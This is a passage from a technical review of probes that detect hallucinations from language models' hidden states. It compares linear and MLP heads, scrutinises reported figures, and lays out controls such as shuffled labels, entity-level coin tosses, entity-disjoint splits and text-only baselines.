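The best weighted sum adds the two numbers and has an AUROC of 0.93. Since each error raises only one number, the sum also includes noise from the other. A head that uses the larger number reaches 0.97, and a small network can learn to do this. Two linear probes, one for each kind of error, could also do this if the higher of their two scores were used.

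An MLP's lead of 0.04 could therefore come from two ordinary linear signals. Interpretability researchers distinguish features that occupy several dimensions from nonlinear ones, partly because of discussions that followed an early version of *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024).

### An MLP on long generated text

Liang and Wang (2025) make the most direct claim that hallucination probes need a nonlinear head, in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*. They attached linear and MLP heads to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they describe as frozen, and trained them on long factual answers with token labels like those Obeso and colleagues used. The MLP compresses the hidden state through several layers and outputs a probability for each token.

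The training loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} + \lambda_{\text{span}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}} + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Focal loss is cross-entropy with less weight on easy examples. Its standard form is $-(1-q)^\gamma \log q$, where $q$ is the probability the head gives to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, a token with $q = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, while one with $q = 0.5$ keeps 25%. This stops the many easy background tokens from dominating training.

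The span loss scores each entity by a weighted average of its token scores, with more weight on the higher ones, which makes it a softer version of Obeso and colleagues' maximum. The sparsity loss discourages high scores on many tokens at once. The KL loss penalises changes in the language model's next-token probabilities. Liang and Wang also discard the labels of spans that contain text to which the language model assigned very low probability.

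The heads were tested on four datasets. Qwen generated the answers in LongFact and its augmented version, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 generated the medical answers in HealthBench and the trivia answers in TriviaQA. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated.

| Dataset | Head | AUROC | Recall at 10% false positives | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
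| LongFact | Linear | 0.902 | 0.689 | 0.902 | 0.883 | 0.528 |
| | MLP | 0.953 | 0.702 | 0.953 | 0.890 | 0.572 |
| LongFact, augmented | Linear | 0.889 | 0.610 | 0.889 | 0.304 | 0.580 |
| | MLP | 0.940 | 0.640 | 0.940 | 0.483 | 0.078 |
| HealthBench | Linear | 0.965 | 0.735 | 0.965 | 0.396 | 0.380 |
| | MLP | 0.955 | 0.770 | 0.955 | 0.323 | 0.490 |
| TriviaQA | Linear | 0.834 | 0.173 | 0.834 | 0.118 | 0.326 |
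| | MLP | 0.922 | 0.689 | 0.922 | 0.389 | 0.448 |

The MLP has higher recall than the linear head at 10% false positives on all four datasets, and higher AUROC on all but HealthBench, where the linear head's is higher. On the augmented set, the MLP catches only 8% of hallucinated tokens at its ordinary threshold, compared with 58% for the linear head. This may just be due to a poorly chosen threshold, since the MLP's recall at 10% false positives is slightly higher on that set.

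### Problems with the numbers

The AUROC and accuracy columns are identical to four decimal places in all eight rows. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on a threshold, so one column is almost certainly a copy of the other.

The remaining columns help to identify the copy. If $A$ is accuracy, $P$ precision and $R$ recall, the share of tokens that are hallucinated must be

$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R(1-P)/P}$$

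The share should be the same for both heads if they were tested on the same data. On HealthBench it is 2.9% for both, so the repeated figure is probably accuracy. If so, a detector that flagged nothing would score 0.971, better than either head. The shares are also close on TriviaQA and the augmented set, at around 6%. On LongFact they are 18% for the linear head and 9% for the MLP, so either at least one LongFact figure is wrong or the heads were tested on different tokens.

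Recall at 10% false positives is also hard to reconcile with some of the AUROCs. As a detector's threshold falls, it normally catches fewer additional hallucinations for each additional false alarm. If that holds for the linear head on HealthBench, its recall of 0.735 at 10% false positives means its AUROC can be at most 0.947, but the reported AUROC is 0.965.

That leaves recall at 10% false positives as the most usable column, and there the MLP's lead is only 0.01 to 0.04 on three of the datasets. TriviaQA is the exception, with a jump from 0.173 to 0.689. But the MLP's figure on TriviaQA, 0.6891, is the same to four decimals as the linear head's on LongFact. This could be a coincidence, but it could also be another copying error, and it affects the largest gain in the table. (Liang and Wang also put the MLP's gain in precision on TriviaQA at over 270%, but the table's own numbers give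 230%.)

It is also unclear whether the language model was really frozen. If it was, its next-token probabilities couldn't change, and the KL loss would have no effect. Yet Liang and Wang report that removing the KL loss lowered AUROC by 0.023, and that the model's language-modelling loss fell faster when they trained the MLP. They also mention LoRA adapters in their description of the KL loss. If adapters were trained alongside the heads, each head received different hidden states, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a nonlinear head.

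### From a higher score to a claim about the model

Liang and Wang explain the MLP's lead by saying that linear probes miss nonlinear structure in the hidden states. The step from "the MLP scores higher" to "the model stores truth nonlinearly" needs at least four premises:

1. Both heads had the same training data, losses and amount of tuning.
2. The linear head was close to the best possible weighted sum.
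3. The MLP read the label from the hidden state and didn't compute it from other features stored there.
4. The MLP's lead persists on new kinds of data.

It is doubtful that the linear and MLP probes were tuned equally. Liang and Wang present the four-part loss as part of the MLP probe's design, and it is unclear whether the linear probe was trained with it too. A difference in loss could easily determine which probe did better. In their tests, removing the sparsity loss lowered AUROC by 0.057 and recall at 10% false positives by 0.139, both larger than the MLP's lead on LongFact. Removing focal loss lowered AUROC by 0.372. They also searched for the best layer by training and validating a probe at each candidate layer, and a probe that had this search would have an advantage over one fixed at the default layer.

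There is also little evidence on the quality of the linear baseline. Long answers provide many labelled tokens, which should make the weights easier to estimate than in a study with a few hundred answers. However, tokens from the same entity share a label and have similar hidden states, so they provide less information than the same number of independent examples. Liang and Wang report no comparison of penalties for the linear head, although changing the penalty alone reversed the order of the two heads in Lee and colleagues' experiments. They do report that the two heads reached similar values of the probe loss, which would be surprising if the MLP had access to a lot of extra information.

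The experiment doesn't test whether the MLP computes the label itself. Rathmayr and colleagues give this as a reason for using a linear head, since a multilayer probe "can compute the target itself". A control task with a fixed random label for each entity would at least show how much more the MLP can memorise than a linear head. A nonlinear head doesn't always do worse on such checks. Li and Subramani found that the MLP's selectivity was mostly no higher than the linear probe's in English, but was higher for several models in Turkish, especially for a word's base form.

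The premise about new data has the most support. HealthBench and TriviaQA both differ from the training answers in subject, and TriviaQA also differs in length. The MLP's recall at 10% false positives is higher on both, but the HealthBench gain is only 0.035, and the TriviaQA gain depends on the doubtful figure. In other work, extra capacity has made transfer worse. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate sources, trained probes on one subject area and tested them on another. For differences in a source's methodology, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 0.67 for an MLP. On OLMo 3.1, the linear probe had 0.92 and the MLP 0.84.

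An MLP is also useful for checking whether a nonlinear signal remains when linear probes fail. In that study, linear probes had failed to transfer to the task of detecting invalid numbers. The MLP also scored close to chance, at 0.53 to 0.55, so the linear form of the original probes probably wasn't the problem.

Liang and Wang's study therefore partly supports the premise about new data and leaves the other three open. An MLP may still be the better detector on their data, but the results don't show in what form the model stores truth.

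### When the MLP does worse

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) found MLP probes less accurate than the two best linear probes, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between two classes). They told four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, to support or refute a statement, sometimes after giving them a relevant passage. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model wrote its response. The difference of means, another linear method, did reasonably well.

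The label in this experiment looks like an exclusive-or. A response counts as true if it supports a true statement or refutes a false one, so the label depends on whether the instruction to support or refute the statement matches the facts. Linear heads could still predict the label, most accurately from the middle layers. The models had probably combined the instruction with their assessment of the statement by those layers, which would allow a weighted sum of the activations to recover the label.

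The MLP's low score is less informative, because a network with hidden layers can closely imitate a linear head, so a much lower score usually means that it overfitted or trained badly. The datasets had only 500 to 1,736 statements, with 80% used for training, and each hidden state had 2,048 to 5,120 numbers. Adarsh and colleagues don't report the MLP's size or tuning when they describe the comparison. Their result is a good reason to try a linear head first on data of this size, but it can't rule out nonlinear structure.

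*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares linear and MLP heads on three models in English, Hindi and Hinglish (a mixture of the two), at two positions in the text. The MLP scored higher in ten of the 18 comparisons, including all six in English, but never by more than 0.030. It did much worse than the linear head with Mistral on Hinglish prompts, scoring 0.699 against 0.893.

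*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) also reports small, fairly consistent gains. Averaged over four models, an MLP with 128 hidden units raised AUROC by 0.011 to 0.039 across four styles of medical writing. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had confidence intervals that didn't overlap, but this is a strict test because two heads can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap.

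### Ready-made answers and generated text

Lee and colleagues, who found almost no difference between the heads on ready-made answers, attribute Liang and Wang's result to the change of setting. This is plausible, since Aiersilan tested the same Qwen model on ready-made answers and found that the MLP led by at most 0.010. Aiersilan also warned that generated text might give different results.

Detecting hallucinations in long-form text could well require a more flexible head. A single token-level head has to detect wrong names, dates and citations while ignoring the words in between. If different errors shift the hidden state in different directions, an MLP can improve on a linear head in the same way it did with the two numbers above.

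The two settings also differ in how the researchers score the heads. Liang and Wang score individual tokens, and the small share of positives in their results suggests that they include background tokens. A head can then do well just by recognising entities. Suppose 20% of tokens belong to entities and a quarter of those are hallucinated. A head that scores every entity token 1 and every other token 0 would have an AUROC of 0.92 without any information about truth. Some of the MLP's lead could come from finding names and dates better.

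Obeso and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only entities. Their linear probe on the same Qwen model had a recall of 0.543 at 10% false positives on LongFact, compared with 0.689 for Liang and Wang's. The training data may also differ, but the gap is consistent with token-level scoring being easier.

A fairer comparison would train both heads on the same generated answers, tune the linear head's regularization penalty, and score whole entities or answers. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by using short answers that the models generated themselves. MLPs usually beat carefully fitted linear heads there, but the label has an exclusive-or form, which favours a nonlinear head.

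## Can the head compute the label itself? A test with balanced labels

A probe trained on plain correct-or-wrong labels can use anything correlated with correctness, such as the length of an answer. To prevent this, Bhandari and colleagues append the word "True" or "False" to a language model's own answer and train the probe to predict whether the word fits. They argue that surface features of the answer can't help with this task. That is right for a linear head that reads those features separately from the word, but an MLP can use them by combining them with the word.

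### Four balanced classes

Suppose the question is which planet is closest to the Sun. The label $z$ is 1 when the appended word fits the answer and 0 when it doesn't.

| Answer | Appended word | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury (correct) | True | 1 |
| Mercury (correct) | False | 0 |
| Venus (wrong) | True | 0 |
| Venus (wrong) | False | 1 |

The training data contain equal numbers of all four classes. If $a$ stands for the question and answer together and $t$ for the appended word, then

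$$P(z=1 \mid a) = P(z=1 \mid t) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Neither the answer nor the word alone predicts the label, so Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a probe can beat chance only by combining the word with the model's representation of whether the answer is correct.

They tested three small instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3 billion). Each model answered each of 20,000 TriviaQA training questions 32 times, and they labeled the responses correct or wrong by fuzzy string matching against the reference answers. After dropping duplicates and balancing the classes, they had 643,000 training pairs for Gemma and 1.22 million for each of the others. The test sets include at most one correct and one wrong answer per question.

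The MLP has hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 units and takes the hidden state at the appended word as input. The linear probes used for comparison are logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and the difference of means. All the probes were trained only on TriviaQA, then tested on HaluEval and on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known entities, without retraining or choosing a new layer.

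### The MLP's lead

The table gives test AUROC. LDA was always the best linear head on TriviaQA, but on the other two datasets the best one varied by model.

| Model | TriviaQA: MLP | Best linear | HaluEval: MLP | Best linear | PopQA: MLP | Best linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.759 | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.653 | 0.558 |
| Llama | 0.687 | 0.610 | 0.710 | 0.633 | 0.678 | 0.661 |
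| Qwen | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.671 | 0.573 | 0.672 |

On TriviaQA, the MLP leads by 0.048 to 0.100 and beats every linear head at every layer tested. It also comes first in five of the six transfer tests, although its lead in two of those five (Llama on PopQA and Qwen on HaluEval) is about one standard error.

Lee and colleagues had found that a badly estimated covariance matrix can make a linear probe look worse than it is, so Bhandari and colleagues checked for this. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the estimated variances spread over roughly

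$$\left[\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2,\ \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2\right]$$

even if every true variance is 1. For Llama, 20,000 examples give a range of 0.37 to 1.94, and the full training set narrows it to 0.90 to 1.10. Using all the data raised LDA's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.557 to 0.610, which closed 41% of the gap to the MLP. Shrinkage then had almost nothing left to fix. Tuning it on the validation data changed test AUROC by at most 0.010.

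The logistic regression baseline still looks weak, trailing LDA by 0.03 to 0.04 on the validation data. This is surprising with so many examples, because logistic regression doesn't need LDA's assumption that the classes are Gaussian. It used the default penalty throughout, whereas the MLP's learning rate and batch size were tuned. The best possible weighted sum may therefore score a little higher than LDA, but it would need a much larger gain to match the MLP on Llama or Qwen, so the nonlinear advantage on this task is probably real.

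The exception, Qwen on PopQA, is odd. All three linear heads beat the MLP there, and the best was the difference of means, which had scored only 0.541 on the TriviaQA validation data. A direction that barely works on the data it came from is unlikely to detect factual errors well on harder questions.

Part of the explanation may be that models often respond to PopQA's ambiguous names by asking which person or place the question means, which the string matching marks as wrong. These requests make up 15.6% of Qwen's PopQA responses and 21.7% of Llama's, but at most 1.35% of any model's TriviaQA responses. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the requests may lower transfer, because the probes have rarely seen them. But they could also raise it. If a quarter of the wrong answers were requests, a head that detected only requests would have an AUROC of 0.625 for correctness. Llama has the most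 requests and also the best PopQA score. However, the difference of means did just as well on HaluEval, where only 5.8% of Qwen's responses were requests, so they can't be the full explanation.

### How a shortcut survives the balancing

Suppose half of a model's answers are short, and short answers are correct 70% of the time and long ones 30%. The appended word then fits in the following shares of cases.

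| | "True" | "False" |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 70% | 30% |
| Long answer | 30% | 70% |

Each row and each column averages 50%, as the balancing requires, so a head that adds a score for length to a score for the word has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But the cells are far from 50%. A small network can give a high score to "short and True" and "long and False", and a low score to the other two combinations. A fitting case then outscores a misfitting one with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ and ties with it with probability 0.42. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.70, even though the network has used no information about truth beyond the length of the answer.

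The same thing happens with any feature that predicts correctness. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer, then

$$P(z=1 \mid a, t=\text{True}) = P(c=1 \mid a), \qquad P(z=1 \mid a, t=\text{False}) = 1 - P(c=1 \mid a)$$

For a given word, the balanced labels are the ordinary correctness labels, reversed if the word is "False". A head that can do the reversal can therefore use all the shortcuts in the original problem. Balancing combines the shortcuts with the word in an exclusive-or, which an MLP can learn but a linear head can't. This may still make the shortcuts harder for an MLP to learn, since length doesn't help until the network has learned how to combine length with the word.

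The 70% figure is realistic. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how well simple features predict correctness for the same Llama model on TriviaQA. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.36, or 0.64 when shorter answers get the higher score. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that length detects TriviaQA hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.640 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.729 for Mistral 7B.

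The four-class MLP scored 0.687 on Llama, not far above van Dijk's 0.64. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because van Dijk used one answer per question, while the balanced test sets often pair a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. Length may predict correctness less well within such pairs. The published scores don't show how much of the 0.687 comes from length.

Question difficulty may also help the probes. The validation data keep every distinct answer, so a question that the model always gets right contributes only correct answers, and a probe can score higher by detecting easy questions. The test sets limit this by keeping at most two answers per question. The MLP's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.08 lower on the test sets than on the validation data, and LDA's fell by similar amounts. Overfitting to the validation data during tuning can hardly explain a drop that large, because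 there were more than 120,000 validation pairs per model. The probes therefore probably rely partly on question difficulty, combined with the appended word.

An older method has a similar problem. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a way to find truth without labels. The method appends "Yes" and "No" to the same question and trains a probe to give the two versions confident probabilities that add up to 1. The hope was that few features other than truth would meet these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the question meets them. If $h$ is the feature, a probe that outputs $h$ for the "Yes" version and $1-h$ for the "No" version has zero loss. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the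 probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word.

Labels rule out that failure because a random word doesn't predict whether an answer is correct, but they don't rule out features that do, such as length. Bhandari and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that the MLPs may themselves be computing something like exclusive-or, which would expose them to the same confounders.

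### Fewer dimensions, and scores below chance

Another of their experiments hints that some shortcuts did survive. They projected Gemma's hidden states onto the directions with the largest singular values in the training data, which are roughly the directions where the states are largest, and retrained the MLP on the result.

| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 (all) | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
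| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 128 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.618 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | not above chance |
| 2 | 0.585 | 0.604 | not above chance |

With 64 directions, the probe keeps 85% of its above-chance score on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. Bhandari and colleagues infer that transfer to PopQA depends on many more dimensions than the TriviaQA results suggest.

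That is one possible reading, but the projection ignores the labels. A single useful direction in which the states vary little would be lost when the projection keeps 64 directions and retained when it keeps 256, so the table doesn't show that the signal occupies hundreds of dimensions. Cho and colleagues used the labels to choose their subspace and needed only two to eight dimensions, although they didn't test on PopQA. The experiment does show that someone who compressed the hidden states and checked the result only on TriviaQA and HaluEval would miss most of the damage.

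With four directions, the probe scored below chance (0.5) on PopQA at 14 of the 16 layers. A head with no information should score above and below 0.5 about equally often, though neighbouring layers have similar states and aren't independent tests. A shortcut that points one way on TriviaQA and the other way on PopQA would likely produce such a consistent reversal, which would be hard to explain if balancing had removed every shortcut.

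### What the linear heads show

The linear probes give the best evidence that the language model itself does some of the computation of the label. Half of the cases with $z=1$ involve correct answers and half involve wrong ones, and the same is true for $z=0$. The average hidden state just before the word is added is therefore the same in both classes, and so is the average of a single bit that records the word. *LEACE* proves that a linear head can't beat a constant score when the class means are equal.

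Yet LDA scored 0.61 to 0.71 on the state after the word, so the model's own layers must have combined the word with something about the answer and stored the result in a form that a weighted sum can extract. LDA accounts for 82% of the MLP's above-chance score on Gemma, 59% on Llama and 57% on Qwen, so the open question about the MLP mainly concerns the remaining share.

A linear probe may still be reading something other than truth. *Compressed Computation* notes that models often make the exclusive-or of two features linearly readable. If a model did this with answer length and the appended word, a linear probe would use that shortcut too. How common this is remains unsettled. In the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one researcher could read each of two features with over 90% accuracy but their exclusive-or with at most 75%, which a head can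 also get by computing a simple "or".

Bhandari and colleagues also tested the probes trained on the state after the word on states from before it, where there was no word to match. On Gemma, the MLP still had an AUROC of 0.703, and logistic regression had 0.639. The MLP may have learned to detect correctness and reverse its output when the word is "False", so that with no word present its output follows correctness. Logistic regression can't make that reversal, so its score suggests that Gemma has a more general feature for whether the text so far is accurate. On Llama and Qwen, the transfer was close to chance or absent.

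### A control that would separate the head from the model

A fairly simple experiment, which Bhandari and colleagues didn't run, could settle much of this. One could take the hidden state at the last token of the answer, before the word is added, and attach one extra number, 1 for "True" and 0 for "False". One could then train the same MLP on this input with the same balanced labels and compare it with the MLP trained on the state after the word.

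In the control, the language model never processes the word, so only the head can compare it with the answer. If the control does as well as the original probe, the original score is no evidence that the model compares the two. If the control does clearly worse, the model contributed something after processing the word.

Probes trained on ordinary correctness labels allow a rough forecast of the control's AUROC. Bhandari and colleagues trained MLPs on the state before the word to predict directly whether the answer was correct. The control could learn the same score and reverse its sign for "False". If the scores of correct and wrong answers are roughly mirror images around zero, the control's AUROC would be about the same as that of the MLPs.

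| Model | Test data | After the word, balanced labels | Before the word, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.752 |
| | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.607 |
| | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.585 |

On TriviaQA, the control would probably match the original probe on Gemma and beat it on Llama, so neither score requires the model to have checked the word. But Qwen's state after the word seems to contain a good deal of information that its earlier state doesn't. The comparison is approximate because the test sets don't always contain the same answers. For example, Qwen's 0.615 comes from only some of the TriviaQA questions.

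The control would also help explain the transfer results, which are the main argument for the balanced labels. Probes with balanced labels did better in five of the six transfer tests, and Bhandari and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary labels let a probe learn shortcuts. But, as they acknowledge, the two kinds of probe also read different tokens. The control keeps the balanced labels and moves the probe back to the earlier token. If it transfers as well as the original on Gemma, the labels explain the gain. If its score drops to around 0.65 on HaluEval and 0.54 on PopQA, the gain came from the later hidden state.

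A more sensitive version would use the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues, with the earlier state and the bit as the baseline. The improvement from adding the later state would measure what the model contributes after the word, even where the later state overlaps with the baseline.

Even a clear contribution would be ambiguous, because an extra token gives the model another position at which to process the finished answer, and this might improve its representation of correctness whatever the word is. To test for that, one could append the same neutral word every time and give the head the "True" or "False" bit separately. If the MLP did just as well with the neutral word, the benefit would come from the extra processing, and the head would still be doing the matching.

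## Checks on hallucination probes: shuffled labels, text-only baselines and new data

The controls for an appended "True" or "False" apply only to probes trained on that task. For ordinary hallucination probes, researchers can retrain the head on shuffled labels, compare it with a text-only classifier, or test it on another dataset. The shuffled-label check is easy to misread because it looks like a control task but measures something else.

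### Why shuffled labels give chance

A shuffled-label check randomly reassigns the labels among the examples and retrains the probe. If two test items end up with different labels, either one is equally likely to be the one labeled hallucinated. Whichever item the probe scores higher, it has a 50% chance of ranking the pair correctly, so its expected AUROC is exactly 0.5.

This argument holds for any probe head, including a lookup table, a linear probe and an adapter probe with 39 million parameters. On TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues trained on about 3,300 items at a time, fewer than the 4,096 weights of a linear probe on Llama. Without a regularisation penalty, that probe could memorise every shuffled label and would still score 0.5 on new items. In a control task, by contrast, a word has the same label every time it appears, so a probe that memorises the labels does better than chance.

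Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.500 ± 0.003 on random labels and say that their check follows Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. A score so close to chance suggests that each example got its own random label. Logistic regression and the MLP both score 0.952 on the real labels, so subtracting 0.500 gives each a "selectivity" of 0.452. But the same 0.5 would be subtracted from any head's score, so the result can't show which head memorises more.

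Chance-level performance on shuffled labels isn't evidence that the probe detects truth, because shuffling removes the labels' correlation with any shortcut as well as with truth.

Shuffling the labels is a good way to detect test labels leaking into training. The argument above assumes that the probe's scores don't depend on the test labels, and a careless procedure can break that assumption. Suppose a researcher has 100 items, half of them hallucinated, and uses all the labels to pick the best of 4,096 features before splitting the data. Even if every feature is independent noise, the best one will have an AUROC of about 0.71 on those items by chance. Running the same procedure on shuffled labels would also give a score well above 0.5, which would expose the mistake. Shuffling wouldn't expose near-identical answers on both sides of the split, because it gives the copies unrelated labels.

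*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of 22 hallucination detectors, uses a weaker version of the shuffled-label check. It shuffles only the test labels, 30 times, and doesn't retrain the probe. Because the probe's outputs stay fixed, the average score has to be close to 0.5, even if the training was faulty. One method scored 1.000 on two datasets, and its shuffled averages were 0.500 and 0.497. Hussain and Kantarcioglu class both perfect scores as artifacts of how the datasets were built.

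The shuffled-label check has the same limit with more than two classes. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether five retrieved documents answer a question, lack the answer or contradict each other. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 language models. Shuffling the labels would bring any classifier down to about 0.33, but that drop would not show whether the original accuracy came from the language model's understanding or from a pattern in how the researchers had assembled the documents.

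### Controls based on position

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shows how a control behaves when its labels can be learned. The researchers copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the second run then gave the right answer. Early states recovered the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could have used position to predict the label.

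The researchers ran a second control in addition to the one with one random label per position. It shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes. The table gives the average AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
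| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Both controls score above the 0.5 that an ordinary shuffle would have given. The random position labels measure how well the probe can recover a position, while the within-position shuffle measures how much knowing the position would help on the real task. The probe recovers position fairly well, but position explains only a small part of its real score.

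The exception was a causal judgement task, where Qwen's real probe scored 0.524, slightly below its control with random position labels. An ordinary shuffle would have made that probe look slightly better than chance.

### A coin toss for every entity

A control task for hallucination probes, with the entity as its unit, could work as follows.

1. List every distinct entity string in the training and test answers, treating "Treaty of Utrecht" and "the Treaty of Utrecht" as the same.
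2. Toss a coin once for each string, weighted to match the overall hallucination rate, and give every occurrence of the string that label.
3. Train each head from scratch on these labels, with the same layer, loss, penalty and number of passes as in the real task.
4. Subtract the head's AUROC on the coin-toss labels from its AUROC on the real ones.

A head that memorised every string perfectly would still have to guess on strings that didn't occur in training. If a share $r$ of the test entities also occur in training, its AUROC would be

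$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)^2$$

because it gets a pair of items in the right order unless both are new, in which case it is right half the time. With $r = 0.4$, the result is 0.82. A minority of recurring entities can therefore make a pure memoriser look like a good detector.

A few common strings, such as "United States", could account for many of the occurrences, so a single toss could change the whole result. Repeating the tosses several times and averaging the results would reduce this problem. Scoring each distinct string once, in addition to scoring every occurrence, would show whether the head had memorised many entities or only the common ones.

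Another useful control, similar to shuffling inside each position, would be to shuffle the real labels separately among dates, names and citations, which keeps each type's error rate. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of citations and dates, with 60% of the citations and 20% of the dates hallucinated. A probe that can only tell citations from dates has an AUROC of 0.71. The coin-toss control doesn't detect this reliance on type, because its labels are unrelated to type.

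### Keeping entities out of the training data

Low selectivity shows that a head can memorise, but the head may not have relied on memorising in the real task. Splitting the data so that no entity appears in both the training and test sets tests this directly, because memorised entity strings can't help on the test set.

Splitting whole answers into training and test sets with no shared entities is impractical, since most long answers share some entity with another answer. It is easier to fix the test set and exclude from the training loss every span whose string occurs in the test set. For comparison, a second probe is trained on the same number of labelled spans without excluding the shared strings. Both probes are tested on the same items, so the difference in their performance estimates how much the recurring entities helped.

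The figures below are invented, for a test set in which 40% of the entities recur in training.

| Head | Real labels | Coin-toss labels | Selectivity | Real labels, no shared entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| MLP | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Adapter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Here the MLP's lead over the linear head disappears when the test entities are new, so the lead probably came from memorised strings. The adapter probe is the least selective of the three, but it keeps its whole lead of 0.06 on new entities, so its capacity to memorise entities doesn't explain why it does better. Its lead could still come from a shortcut or from a skill the adapters learned from the labels, and an entity split can't detect either.

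Some existing designs come close to this split. Azaria and Mitchell held out a whole topic. Haller and colleagues used the same statements but mixed the topics and divided them at random, so statements about the same city or company could appear in both the training and test sets. Their AUROCs of 0.96 and above therefore come from a weaker test of generalisation than Azaria and Mitchell's.

Huq and colleagues replaced real entities with invented ones, each unique in the dataset, and kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split. But their distractor documents come from other questions, so a name can still appear on both sides.

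### Baselines that read only the text

A text-only baseline uses the same labels and split as the probe but not the hidden states. The simplest one ranks answers by length. Lee and colleagues found that this gave an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval-Dialogue and 0.511 on FaithDial. Removing the part of the signal that length could explain changed their probe's score by at most 0.003. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't rely on length, but it provides little evidence about other surface features, such as a tendency for correct answers to contain "no" or "nothing".

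One bit can be a strong baseline. Dubanowska and colleagues noticed that RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured record. The descriptions contain far more hallucinations than the other answers. For Llama 2 7B, they make up about 54% of the hallucinated test answers and 12% of the correct ones. Flagging every description and nothing else therefore gives an AUROC of

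$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.54 - 0.12) = 0.71$$

This rule matches published scores of 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, a detector based on attention and feed-forward activity. A linear probe could also identify the description task perfectly from the hidden state, so any head could have used the shortcut.

Scores within each task show how much was left. Dubanowska and colleagues trained their own probes on the same model.

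| Head | Questions | Descriptions | Summaries | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| SAPLMA (an MLP) | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |

The combined scores are higher than any of the separate ones because ranking descriptions above everything else raises a head's combined score. Most of the MLP's apparent success seems to come from this. The linear head also benefits, but it detects noticeably more than the MLP within each task.

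A weak classifier makes a baseline less informative. Huq and colleagues trained logistic regression on word frequencies in the question and documents, and it reached an accuracy of 0.356, barely above chance. A language model trained to judge whether one text supports another reached 0.369 without further training. These results seem to show that surface features of the text contain no useful signal.

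But logistic regression on word frequencies adds up evidence one word at a time, so it can't detect that two documents are similar. Similarity is a strong clue in this dataset because each conflicting set contains an original document and a copy with the answer changed. A program that measured the similarity between every pair of documents would probably find nearly all the conflicts. If it then guessed between the other two classes, its accuracy would be about 0.67, close to the 0.69 that the probe reached on the smallest language model. This would not explain the larger models' scores of up to 0.91.

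### Benchmarks that give the answer away

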